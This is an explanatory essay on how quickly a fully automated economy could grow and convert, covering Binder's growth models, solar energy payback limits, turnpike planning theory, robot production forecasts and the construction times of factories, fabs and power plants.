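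Suppose an old steel mill employed 45 more workers than a modern mill with the same output but had $2 million less machinery. If each worker earned $70,000 a year, the old mill's wages would be over $3 million a year higher. Robots to replace those 45 workers would cost about $500,000, so the old mill would tie up $1.5 million less capital than the modern one, and the economy could copy it sooner.

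The economy of 1947 couldn't make robots or computer chips, so Binder combines it with later ones. He treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as islands that trade with each other, and only the 2017 island builds robots and computers. For 97 products that are similar enough to compare across the years, a computer program finds the combination of sources that allows the fastest growth. The islands can't mix methods within a product, so choosing a 1972 aluminium smelter also means using 1972 construction and 1972 law firms.

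He then makes three other changes. First, an economy without human workers doesn't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Second, every plant could move closer to the productivity of the best ones, though the estimate of this gain depends on evidence about management. Third, machines and buildings could be cheaper and less durable. Building a machine to last 30 years makes little sense if the economy doubles every year, because by the end of the machine's life the economy would be about a billion times larger.

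With only the most comparable products and the removal of things for human workers, growth reaches 1.12 a year, a doubling in about seven and a half months. With all the changes, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84. Binder's central estimate is one to two a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The slower end of that range has better support. The AI model Claude estimated the limits on how far engineers could lighten each kind of capital, without using measurements, and the 1947 figures use some capital data from 1963.

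These rates also assume that AI removes all time spent on permits and regulation, and that construction is as fast as today's best examples. Delays matter more when growth is this fast, as they did in the two-industry economy with doubled hours. The estimate also leaves out consumption. With the saving behaviour that gave the earlier figure of 2.2 years, four to eight months becomes roughly seven to 14 months.

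### Physical limits on energy

A faster-growing economy needs more energy, and existing production methods limit how quickly it can be supplied. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (Binder, 2026), replacing fossil fuels with present-day solar farms cuts growth from 1.15 a year to 0.48, even before counting construction delays. Growth is limited by solar power's payback time, which is how long the industry's capital must run to produce enough electricity to replace itself, counting what its suppliers use. If payback takes 1.57 years, growth can't exceed 1 ÷ 1.57, or 0.64 a year. The equivalent time for machine tools is about a month.

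The economist Derek Lemoine reaches a related conclusion from growth theory. In *Energy and Growth* (2025), he argues that only a manufactured energy resource, such as solar panels, can sustain growth in the long run. The panels must either return enough energy for the energy spent on them or be made by robots that are themselves made by robots.

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar objected that their fastest doubling times were too short for factories running on solar power, because building the panels takes energy. Part 4 tests that objection by designing the lightest solar grid that known physics seems to allow.

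Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel would last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two light-absorbing layers each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. Batteries that store energy by turning iron oxide into iron would supply power at night, and aluminium lines would carry the system's electricity 1,000 kilometres. The whole system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in 10.4 days.

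Building the factories takes energy as well, and fast growth leaves each factory less time to earn it back. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, has to run for about 16 days before the energy in its output matches the energy in the cell itself. Adding up 36 such processes gives:

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is now the growth rate per day. The 10.4 days are the payback time if factories were free, and 154g is the extra time that factories add. The solution is g = 0.054 a day, which means a doubling in 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise this to 16. Across four versions of the grid, with allowances for transport, Binder gets doubling times of ten days to a month.

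He sized the factories with Claude's help, and most are lighter than today's. If they needed as much capital as today's factories, the grid would still double in 32 days, so the result doesn't depend much on those guesses. The batteries are less certain. One of their catalysts has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year.

Some materials would also run short. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both used in the light-absorbing layers, would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings from the world's present power. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

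Living things copy themselves much faster than this. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that live on sunlight, double every couple of hours in good conditions. Photosynthesis is less efficient than solar power, since plants store at most 3 to 6% of the energy in sunlight while commercial solar panels convert more than 20%. These microbes can still double quickly because they are tiny, build themselves from water, air and a few minerals, and use energy where they capture it. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances, so they could not power an economy.

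Microscopic machines might multiply as fast as algae and supply power as usefully as a power station. If they had to store energy overnight and move it across a country, they would need much the same batteries and cables, and doubling would still take weeks. If they did all their work on the spot, energy limits alone would not rule out doubling in several days. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of days or weeks for nanotechnology is therefore compatible with the energy limits, but the shorter end requires an economy that hardly moves power.

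Most of what an economy builds is more complicated than a sheet of plastic film. If energy were free, today's methods would allow growth of only about 1.5 a year, up from 1.15, because steel and machine tools would then limit it. Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up too, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains. Doubling in weeks is a limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and no one has shown that a whole economy could grow that fast.

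One reader who had modelled a machine shop that copies itself suggested making everything smaller as another way to speed up growth. Many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and shrinking the shop by that much in the model cut its doubling time to about five weeks. Each product would then weigh 1/125 as much, so the small economy would eventually have to build a full-sized one. Ovens and electric motors also gain less from shrinking than cutting tools do.

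### What if machines can't make everything?

The economy can sustain the von Neumann rate only if it can produce every essential input. Suppose every machine in the two-industry economy needs an hour of human inspection a week. The economy can grow at 0.40 a year only until the inspectors have no hours left, and after that it can grow no faster than the number of inspectors grows.

A task matters in this way only if it is part of the loop of machines making machines. Binder notes that physical growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Whether it can repair a smelter or adjust a chip-making machine would matter. If one-twentieth of the work resisted automation, Binder expects that the economy could grow twentyfold before workers ran out. That is 4.3 doublings, which would take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. Engineers would have about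 that long to automate the remaining work, or less if the work is slow to learn.

Chip production may be the hardest to expand. A reader of the first instalment expected advanced semiconductors to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. djbinder replied that they are too small a share of the capital, and that the economy could compensate for long production times by building more chip factories in advance. In his model, data centres account for only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy. The reader still questioned whether any amount of money could rapidly expand such a complex industry, and thought the shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling.

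An industry's share of output is a poor guide to how hard the industry is to expand. The model assumes that doubling the number of chip factories only requires doubling every input, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, which very few firms know how to make. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that his tables could hide the problem by including chips in a larger industry. The obvious next test would be to add separate columns for the most advanced chips and for the machines that make them.

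## How long would today's economy take to convert?

A fully automated American economy could double in about a year if it had the right mix of industries. Today's mix is wrong for this because it has plenty of shops, hospitals and houses but few machine tools and almost no robots. Binder's short formula for the conversion time gives about five years, and in Binder's model of 71 industries, electricity output takes four to five years to double. The two results agree partly by luck, because the formula makes two simplifications that bias its estimate in opposite directions.

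### A growing sector inside an ordinary economy

Suppose investors use part of today's output to build automated factories, mines and power stations. This automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows at the maximum rate, g. The rest of the economy stays the same size and supplies the new sector with machinery and buildings worth a fraction f of GDP each year. If K is the automated sector's capital and Y is today's GDP, then:

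dK/dt = gK + fY

The sector builds gK a year for itself and receives fY from outside. It starts with nothing, so after t years its capital is:

K(t) = (fY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the whole of today's economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, the sector needs capital of vY to do that. Setting K equal to vY and solving for the time gives:

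T = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gv ÷ f)

The United States puts about 13% of GDP into physical capital. Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on f, since the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that automated factories couldn't use. A growth rate (g) of 0.6 a year and a capital-output ratio (v) of 3 are close to the American figures. With those values, gv ÷ f is 13.8, and the first doubling takes ln(1 + 13.8) ÷ 0.6, or 4.5 years. Binder's answer is about five. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, the formula gives 12.5 years, and Binder gives about twelve.

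The table shows the first doubling time in years for other values, still with a capital-output ratio of 3.

| Outside investment, share of GDP | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 3% | 11.4 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Outside investment matters little because the automated sector soon builds most of its capital itself. If the rest of the economy invests 13% of GDP in the sector for four and a half years, it supplies capital worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP, only a fifth of what the sector owns by then. With half the outside investment, the sector needs roughly one more doubling, which takes 14 months. Cutting outside investment from 13% to 0.1% takes about seven halvings and adds eight years. Halving the growth rate causes a longer delay than halving outside investment. It delays the first doubling by as much as cutting outside investment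 from 13% of GDP to 3%.

Savings still have to fund the conversion. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that some of these savings come from workers, whose incomes automation may reduce, so very fast automation could undermine its own funding. They define "breakaway" as the point where savings from the income of machines and AI can pay for further automation without savings from wages. An economy can reach it even while automation lowers output, if enough income moves from workers to the owners of machines.

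Binder's formula suggests that losing workers' savings would delay the process but not stop it. If workers had supplied half the outside investment and then saved nothing, the first doubling would take about 13 months longer. The owners' spending matters more. If they spent half of what the automated sector earned, its growth rate would fall to 0.3 and the first doubling would take almost seven years.

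One of the formula's simplifications makes the conversion look too slow. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 60 cents a year for every dollar of capital. Its capital-output ratio therefore can't be higher than about 1.7, well below the ratio of 3 for today's economy, which includes houses and offices. With a ratio of 1.7, the first doubling takes 3.6 years.

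The formula also overstates how fast the conversion would be, because it assumes that investment worth 13% of GDP can take whatever form the automated sector needs. About a third of that investment is housing, and builders can't just switch to making machine tools. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares each industry's current share of output with its share in the fastest-growing economy.

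| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six industries would have to grow from a tenth of American output to over three-fifths. The shares are in current dollars, and prices would shift as the mix changed, so they show the direction of the change better than its size. Machinery's share would have to rise the most, 16-fold. Even investors with unlimited money could not buy enough machines, because nobody has built the factories to make them.

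### The planner's problem

To account for this shortage, Binder's larger model represents 71 industries separately. An imaginary planner decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its capacity allows. Everything that factories use up, households consume or builders install has to come out of current production. The planner can leave a plant idle or let it wear out, but in the basic version the planner can't turn it back into steel and concrete.

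Household consumption and net exports stay at today's level, so all additional output goes into investment. Holding net exports fixed is a cautious assumption for one country, which could buy machine tools from Germany or Japan, but it is right for the world as a whole, which has no one to import from.

The planner also needs a goal, such as producing the most electricity, tanks or shoes by some date. If that date is far enough away, the choice of goal hardly affects what the planner should do in the early years. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after an old American word for a toll motorway. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) traces the name to 1958, when the economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors compared the fastest-growing mix of industries to a fast road "paralleled by a network of minor roads". A driver should take the fast road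 on a long journey, even if it adds a few miles at each end, but not on a trip to the next village.

Suppose each unit of productive capacity can either build more capacity, which grows at a continuous rate of 60% a year, or build one house a year. A planner who wants as many houses as possible in ten years could start on them at once and finish ten for every initial unit of capacity. If the planner instead built only capacity until 20 months before the deadline and then switched to houses, the total would be about 247. The best time to switch is 1 ÷ g years before the deadline, where g is the growth rate, which is 20 months here. The same rule holds for ships or hospitals, and for a deadline 30 years away. If the deadline is less than 20 months away, the planner should build houses from the first day, so a government that expected a war within a year would gain nothing by expanding capacity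 first.

Trélat and Zuazua prove a precise version for problems in which the system responds linearly to decisions and costs rise with the square of the distance from a target. If H is the length of the period, the distance between the best path and the turnpike at time t is at most a constant multiplied by:

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(H − t))

The first term shrinks after the start, and the second becomes large only near the end. Neither the constant nor the rate ν depends on the length of the period. In their version the turnpike is a fixed state, while in Binder's model it is a mix of industries that keeps growing. In both, the path moves to the turnpike, follows it and then leaves it.

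Economists have applied the idea to real countries before. Tsukui (1968), in *Application of a turnpike theorem to planning for efficient accumulation*, used Japan as an example. But most of the theory concerns the long middle stretch. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, for instance, equates the best path with the path of maximum growth "apart from an initial transient". How fast an economy could transform depends on that transient, and Binder has to compute its length numerically.

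### Why electricity takes four years and then two

Binder has the planner aim for the largest possible economy with the fastest-growing mix at the end of the period. The table shows how many years electricity and other utilities take to reach two, four and eight times their present output if new plants start work immediately.

| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times | Doubling time at maximum growth |
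|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing cost money, present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Same costs, plants run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

At present hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5, close to the limit of 1.3. The first is slow because power stations need turbines, transformers, steel and concrete, and the industries that make them start out far too small. The planner spends much of the first period enlarging those industries, so machinery output doubles within months while electricity lags. By the time electricity has doubled, the economy has nearly the right mix of industries, and the next doubling doesn't need this preparation.

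Robot supply does not slow the conversion in this model. With plants running around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Robots cost little compared with the power stations and metalworks that have to grow with them.

The construction lag, the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital producing anything, makes a large difference. If plants run around the clock and the lags are those Binder used for maximum growth, about half a year for buildings and a month for equipment, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4.

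Every half-year of lag adds around a year and a half, because doubling the electricity supply takes several rounds of building, and each has to wait for the one before it. Machine-tool makers need new plants before they can equip turbine factories, and those factories have to open before anyone can install the turbines.

Binder's work gives a doubling time of about four years in two different cases. With no lags, and with factories and power stations running their present hours, electricity takes 4.3 years to double. Running them day and night cuts almost two years, but realistic lags add nearly two back. If they can't run day and night, the first doubling would take about six years, assuming a half-year lag adds as much time at present hours as it does at longer ones.

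### How much people would have to save

If consumption stays steady while output grows, the investment share rises very quickly. Binder doesn't use Ramsey's model for the transition because he sees no good reason to trust any particular theory of saving in such an economy. An arms race could raise saving, and attractive new goods could lower it, so he tries simple rules instead.

In one version, consumption starts to grow after a year. It can't grow sooner because some industries already use their entire surplus to supply consumers, leaving nothing for expansion. Even with consumption growing fairly fast after that, electricity doubles in 3.2 years instead of 2.4 (both figures exclude lags).

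In another version, the planner can invest no more than a fixed share of GDP, and consumption can never fall below today's level. The table gives how many years electricity takes to double and, in brackets, to quadruple, with all plants running around the clock.

| Most the economy can invest | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
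| 50% of GDP | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

Binder's range of four to five years comes from the middle of this table. An economy that invests half its output takes only about two months longer than one with no limit on investment. Investing more than about 70% brings no benefit because the machinery and metal industries can't expand any faster. When 60 to 80% of GDP goes into investment, consumption starts lower than on the low-saving paths but overtakes them within a few years.

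Binder describes 30% as roughly today's saving rate, but American private investment is only 18% of GDP. In his closest case, an economy that invests 20%, electricity takes just under six years to double even without lags. A half-year lag adds a year and a half in the 30% case. If it added the same here, the first doubling would take a little over seven years. The estimate of four to five years therefore depends on people saving far more than they do now.

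Existing plants would also have to run much harder at the start. An economy that produces 100 and consumes 80 would have to raise output to 160 to invest half of it without cutting consumption. New factories take time to build, so in the first months nearly all the extra output must come from the old ones.

### Why old buildings and machines save only months

A planner might try to speed up the transformation by converting or taking apart what already exists. The United States has far more housing, offices and shops than a fast-growing economy needs, and in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superintelligent managers to convert car factories within months. Binder tests this idea by letting the planner demolish any building or machine and use part of its value elsewhere. For example, a car factory could become a robot factory, or supply its steel and equipment to another site.

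Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large part of that value, electricity would double at most a few months sooner. Most buildings and machines already make things that people want, so taking them over would lower consumption, which the model doesn't allow. Most of the surplus is housing, and emptying houses would not help much because they contain little that a smelter could use.

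Households could also put off buying cars and appliances, which would free the factories that make them. Binder finds a negligible effect because he counts these durable goods as less than 2% of consumption. Households spend several times that share on them at retail prices, though that spending includes imports and retailers' margins. The gain may therefore be somewhat larger than he finds, particularly for an economy short of metalworking capacity.

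The quick factory conversions in *AI 2027* are still possible. A few car plants could be making a million robots a month well before the electricity supply doubled, because robots are a small part of what the economy has to build.

### What would move the date?

Binder measures conversion time from full automation. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive tasks before physical ones, so AGI would probably come earlier. In the meantime, firms would build robot factories and machine-tool plants, so some of the conversion would already be done when full automation arrived. In the simple formula, an automated sector that already owned capital worth a tenth of GDP, or about $3 trillion, would bring the first doubling forward by about eight months.

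Binder mentions this head start and two delays that his model leaves out. Investors might hesitate before moving their money, and the first automated building crews would be slower than later ones because they would still be learning. He doesn't estimate the size of either delay. A year of hesitation would make every date a year later. Slow early crews could cause a longer delay, because late completion of the first machine-tool plants would hold up everything those plants were meant to equip.

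The first doubling might not be much slower if people still had to do a few of the tasks. Binder thinks that more people might work in factories during the boom. They could staff extra shifts in existing plants until there were enough robots, which would help plants run for the long hours that the estimate requires.

The model also leaves out regulatory delay, whose effect depends on when it occurs. A planner who knows that a permit takes a year can apply a year ahead for every plant after the first few, so the whole schedule slips by about a year. A court order that halts half-built power stations for a year does more harm, because the steel and turbines in them can't be used anywhere else. Such a halt has the same effect as a longer construction lag, and an extra year of lag on every project would add about three years to the first doubling. Binder agrees that regulation would slow an industrial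 explosion, but he expects builders to move to places that allow it.

High investment also needs political consent. Total consumption never falls in the planner's path, but the model includes only the national total. People who lose their wages could become much poorer while the owners of machines consume more. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* feared that the boom would raise interest rates and the prices of energy and raw materials just as automation cut people's pay. Millions who had moved to worse jobs could then be unable to repay or refinance their debts. Governments might tax the boom to support households. If that cut the investment share from 50% of GDP to 30%, the first doubling would take about a year longer, assuming a half-year lag. Spending the same money on halting construction would delay the doubling far more.

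Using only 71 industries probably makes the conversion look easier than it is. A tractor plant and a machine-tool plant both count as machinery, so the planner can switch freely from one to the other. A real factory would need new tools, suppliers and designs. The estimate of maximum growth is almost the same with 71 industries as with 398, but that comparison applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. It doesn't measure how many small shortages the 71-industry version misses during the conversion.

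On the other hand, Binder keeps 2017 production methods throughout. When he lets those methods change, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a maximum growth rate of one to two a year. At 1.2 a year, the first doubling would take 2.8 years by the simple formula. But today's factories would not use the new methods immediately, so the new methods would speed up growth less in the early years than in the later ones.

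### Would competing investors take the same path?

Binder's planner also has perfect foresight. It knows years ahead how many turbines, cranes and robots every industry will need, so it never builds too many of one and too few of another. In the economy of machines and materials from the last section, the best split was 50 machines building more machines and 50 producing materials, which gave a growth rate of 0.40. With 40 building machines and 60 producing materials, the rate would be 0.30. Misallocating ten machines in a hundred therefore cuts the growth rate by a quarter for as long as the mistake lasts.

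In theory, markets could manage this without a planner. The second welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, competitive markets can produce any efficient outcome if people start with the right distribution of wealth. The economist Edmond Malinvaud extended it to markets that go on forever, as Sinn (1987) notes. If investors could buy and sell turbines for delivery at every future date, turbine makers could judge how much to expand from the high prices for later delivery. Very high investment would also require owners who wanted to save that much.

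Real investors can't trade that far ahead, and without such markets they may not find the turnpike. The economist Frank Hahn showed in the 1960s that when an economy has several kinds of capital, its growth path may be indeterminate, meaning that the same factories and workers could lead to several different futures, some of which never settle into balanced growth. An economy with only one kind of capital doesn't have this problem. Shell and Stiglitz (1967) examined the problem in a model where investors seek the highest short-run profit and correctly foresee only how prices are about to change.

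Caton and Shell, in *An Exercise in the Theory of Heterogeneous Capital Accumulation*, describe the balanced path as a saddlepoint. A marble rolling along the ridge of a saddle rolls off to one side unless it starts on exactly the right line. Similarly, the economy reaches the balanced path only if it starts with exactly the right prices. Suppose turbines are slightly too expensive compared with machine tools. Investors will hold them only if they expect the price to keep rising enough to make up for the low earnings. If it does rise, manufacturers build more turbines, each turbine earns less, and the price has to rise faster still. On such paths, some goods eventually become worthless compared with others.

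An investor who could see that far ahead would never pay the inflated price, so the danger comes from short-sighted investors. Superintelligent investors might see much further than people do, but each would still have to predict what its rivals would build. A state planner with the same intelligence could choose the whole mix of investments at once, so it would have to guess less, but it would make larger mistakes if its figures were wrong.

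Prices would still achieve much of what a planner would. The bidding for machinery and builders that Binder expects would bring underused factories back into full production and shift resources from replacing worn-out equipment to building robots and new plants. A shortage of transformers would raise their price, giving firms a strong reason to build more transformer factories. A bubble might leave the economy with too many turbines for a year or two, but the owner of an idle turbine factory would have a strong incentive to sell its machine tools.

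The five-year doubling of GDP in *GATE* weakly supports this view, because the model calculates the amount of investment instead of taking it as an input. But the model starts from partial automation and doesn't measure electricity.

Markets would probably match the planner's choice of industries more closely than its rate of saving. High returns would encourage owners to reinvest, but would also make them richer and so able to spend more.

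## How quickly can robots, factories and power supply be built?

Binder's estimate of four to five years assumes that builders can finish a typical factory or power station in about a year. In his model, robots never delay the conversion. Present engineering supports the assumption about robots better than the one about building times.

### How many robots could factories make by 2030?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, April 2026) examines how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as factories could make. It assumes that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that help to build more robots. A superintelligent planner should therefore be able to expand production faster than the study estimates.

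Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity. Four-legged robots, which companies already use for inspection and security, are a better guide, and their output has doubled every ten months.

Denain and Rivière estimate the effect of a surge in demand from how much faster production grew during wars. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, a 2.2-fold acceleration. Soviet tank production accelerated about 1.4-fold. They apply this range of 1.4 to 2.2 to robots, but two of their cases fall outside it. American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, while the war in Ukraine accelerated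 world output of video-guided drones only 1.2-fold. The result depends on which of these products robots most resemble, and Denain and Rivière can't tell whether their range is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

They then assume the surge begins at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly output three years later, first from the wartime cases and then from what factories and parts suppliers could produce.

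| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Yearly output by end of 2030, from past surges | Clearly achievable | Plausible if expansion goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 3–8 million | no estimate | no estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
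| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 150–600 million | no estimate | no estimate |

The figure for robotic arms comes from applying the 10 to 16 month doubling time they expect for mature products after a surge, and is not their own estimate.

Humanoids do worse in the detailed estimate partly because factories take time to build. Denain and Rivière allow six to nine months to build one in China and at least two years in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant takes only six to ten months. They base their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, a factory owned by the robot maker Agility, which makes at most 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. If RoboFab reached 60% of that target, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.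 The estimate for running them may be far too low, since RoboFab's staffing plan, scaled up to the same floor space, gives nearly 800,000 workers, though that is still only about half a per cent of the American workforce.

Parts are a tighter limit. The scarcest is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, output couldn't exceed 500,000 a year. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers of all types.

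Denain and Rivière think a surge could raise reducer production 10 to 30 times by 2030, because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the accuracy needed for chips. Under current plans, production would rise about fourfold. The estimate of five to ten million humanoids depends heavily on their judgement about the surge. Other parts would run short next, since ten million humanoids would use eight times as many torque sensors and more than twice as many servo motors as the world now makes.

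Cost is a smaller obstacle. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that each doubling of production lowers the cost of a robot by 20%, as happened with solar power. After ten doublings, a $100,000 humanoid would cost about $10,000. At that price, ten million would cost about $100 billion.

With human managers, the whole world would take three years to approach the million robots a month in *AI 2027*, even if the expansion went well. Binder's path is easier to match. It has about 20 million robots in the fourth year, and factories would have made roughly that many by then if humanoid output reached ten million a year after three years and doubled in the next. But Binder's robots are all in the United States, and most of the reducer and robot makers that are expanding quickly are in China.

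### Car plants and chip plants

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the usual example of fast construction. Its often-quoted build time of 168 days counts only working days and, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*, covers only the time from permits to the electricity connection. Tesla broke ground in January 2019. The first phase of construction took seven months, according to *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase* (Liao, 2019), and the assembly lines came later. Tesla announced trial production on 23 October, about nine months after breaking ground.

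Permits and financing delayed Tesla very little, because officials approved the plant quickly and state-owned banks lent money for it. The company's battery factory in the same district also took nine months from the start of construction to its first product, according to the Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. Human builders probably need close to nine months for the physical work on a familiar kind of factory.

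A chip fabrication plant, or fab, takes at least twice as long. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, examined about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 and found that production began an average of 682 days after construction started. In the 2010s the average was 642 days in Taiwan, 675 in China and 918 in the United States. These figures exclude any time spent getting permits before construction, so that time can't explain why American fabs took longer.

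Experience partly explains why fabs are built faster in Taiwan than in the US. In Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 fabs, compares a very large Taiwanese fab that took about 20 months with an American norm of 38, including permits and design. He says Taiwanese drawings leave out half the detail that Western builders expect because the crews do the same work every day. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* points out that American crews also don't build around the clock. AI could supply much of the missing experience, and robots could work at night. Blaschitz also recommends testing a digital copy of the fab before construction, to find mistakes while they are cheap to fix.

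C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts", SemiWiki reports. Engineers spend much of the second period raising the yield, the share of chips that work, because a new factory makes too many faulty ones. A wafer takes weeks or months to pass through hundreds of steps, so engineers must wait that long to see the full effect of a change. Better analysis would reduce the number of trials but would not shorten each one.

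### Turbines, transformers and power stations

A large gas power station normally takes two to three years to build, and in 2026 the wait for its turbine can be longer. The wait is about three years at Siemens Energy, and GE Vernova's deliveries run as late as 2031 (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). GE Vernova has 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract and makes about 20 gigawatts a year, so it has almost six years of work. Customers spend most of their wait in the queue behind earlier orders.

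A planner could reorder that queue, but shortening it would require more production. GE Vernova plans to make 24 gigawatts of gas turbines a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). At that growth rate, about 12% a year, output would double in just over six years.

Physical limits probably don't set the pace at which GE Vernova expands turbine production. The company is expanding mostly by putting new machines into existing plants, about 400 of them by the end of 2026, and an analyst cited by Jaffe thinks the increase to 30 gigawatts depends on more firm orders. GE Vernova's chief executive told investors in October that orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Turbine makers had too much capacity for much of the past decade, so they have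 good reason to be careful. A government could remove the risk of overcapacity by guaranteeing to buy the turbines. That would probably speed up expansion, though we can't tell from the order books by how much.

Transformer waiting times show more clearly how much of a delay is queueing rather than production. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that the average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. Winding the coils, drying the insulation and testing the finished unit can't have become much slower in three years, so at least 70 of those 120 weeks were spent waiting for a factory slot or materials. Custom specifications add to the delay, and a planner could avoid many of them by ordering standard designs.

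In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers in the United States. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits, over 12 months for most transformers and over 24 for the largest, and expects a large amount of new factory capacity in 2026. Even with enough equipment, new power lines would be slow to build. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, permits are still the main cause of delay in transmission projects.

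Solar farms need less physical work. Crews can usually build a large one in about a year because they repeat the same small job thousands of times. Connecting it to the grid takes longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its grid connection request to commercial operation.

Nuclear plants take the longest to build. The third reactor at Vogtle, in Georgia, entered service in July 2023, more than ten years after workers poured its first concrete. In the 1990s, Japanese builders took a little over three years to connect Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a reactor of a different design, to the grid. Most of the extra time at Vogtle went on rework, late design changes and the bankruptcy of the main contractor. But nine months passed between loading the fuel and commercial service, and much of that time was spent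 on tests that every new reactor must undergo.

### Why are large projects late?

Vogtle is an extreme case of a common problem. Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. On average, nuclear power stations cost 120% more than planned, while solar farms cost 1% more. Flyvbjerg thinks repetition accounts for much of the difference, because a crew that installs thousands of identical panels learns quickly and rarely runs into surprises.

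If an economy built the same factory hundreds of times, each one would probably become faster and cheaper to build, as solar panels have. Its first automated mine or chip plant would be more like a nuclear reactor, which is slow and expensive to build.

Overruns also reflect errors in the forecast. If builders promise a bridge in three years and finish it in five, a better forecaster would have promised five, but the bridge would have opened no sooner. Accurate dates still save time elsewhere, because people building things that depend on the bridge can plan around them.

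### What happened when money poured into data centres

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $114 billion a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Their spending has therefore doubled about every 16 months and now equals about 2.4% of American GDP, though some of the money is spent abroad.

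The data centres themselves can go up quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days, and it doubled the number about three months later. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

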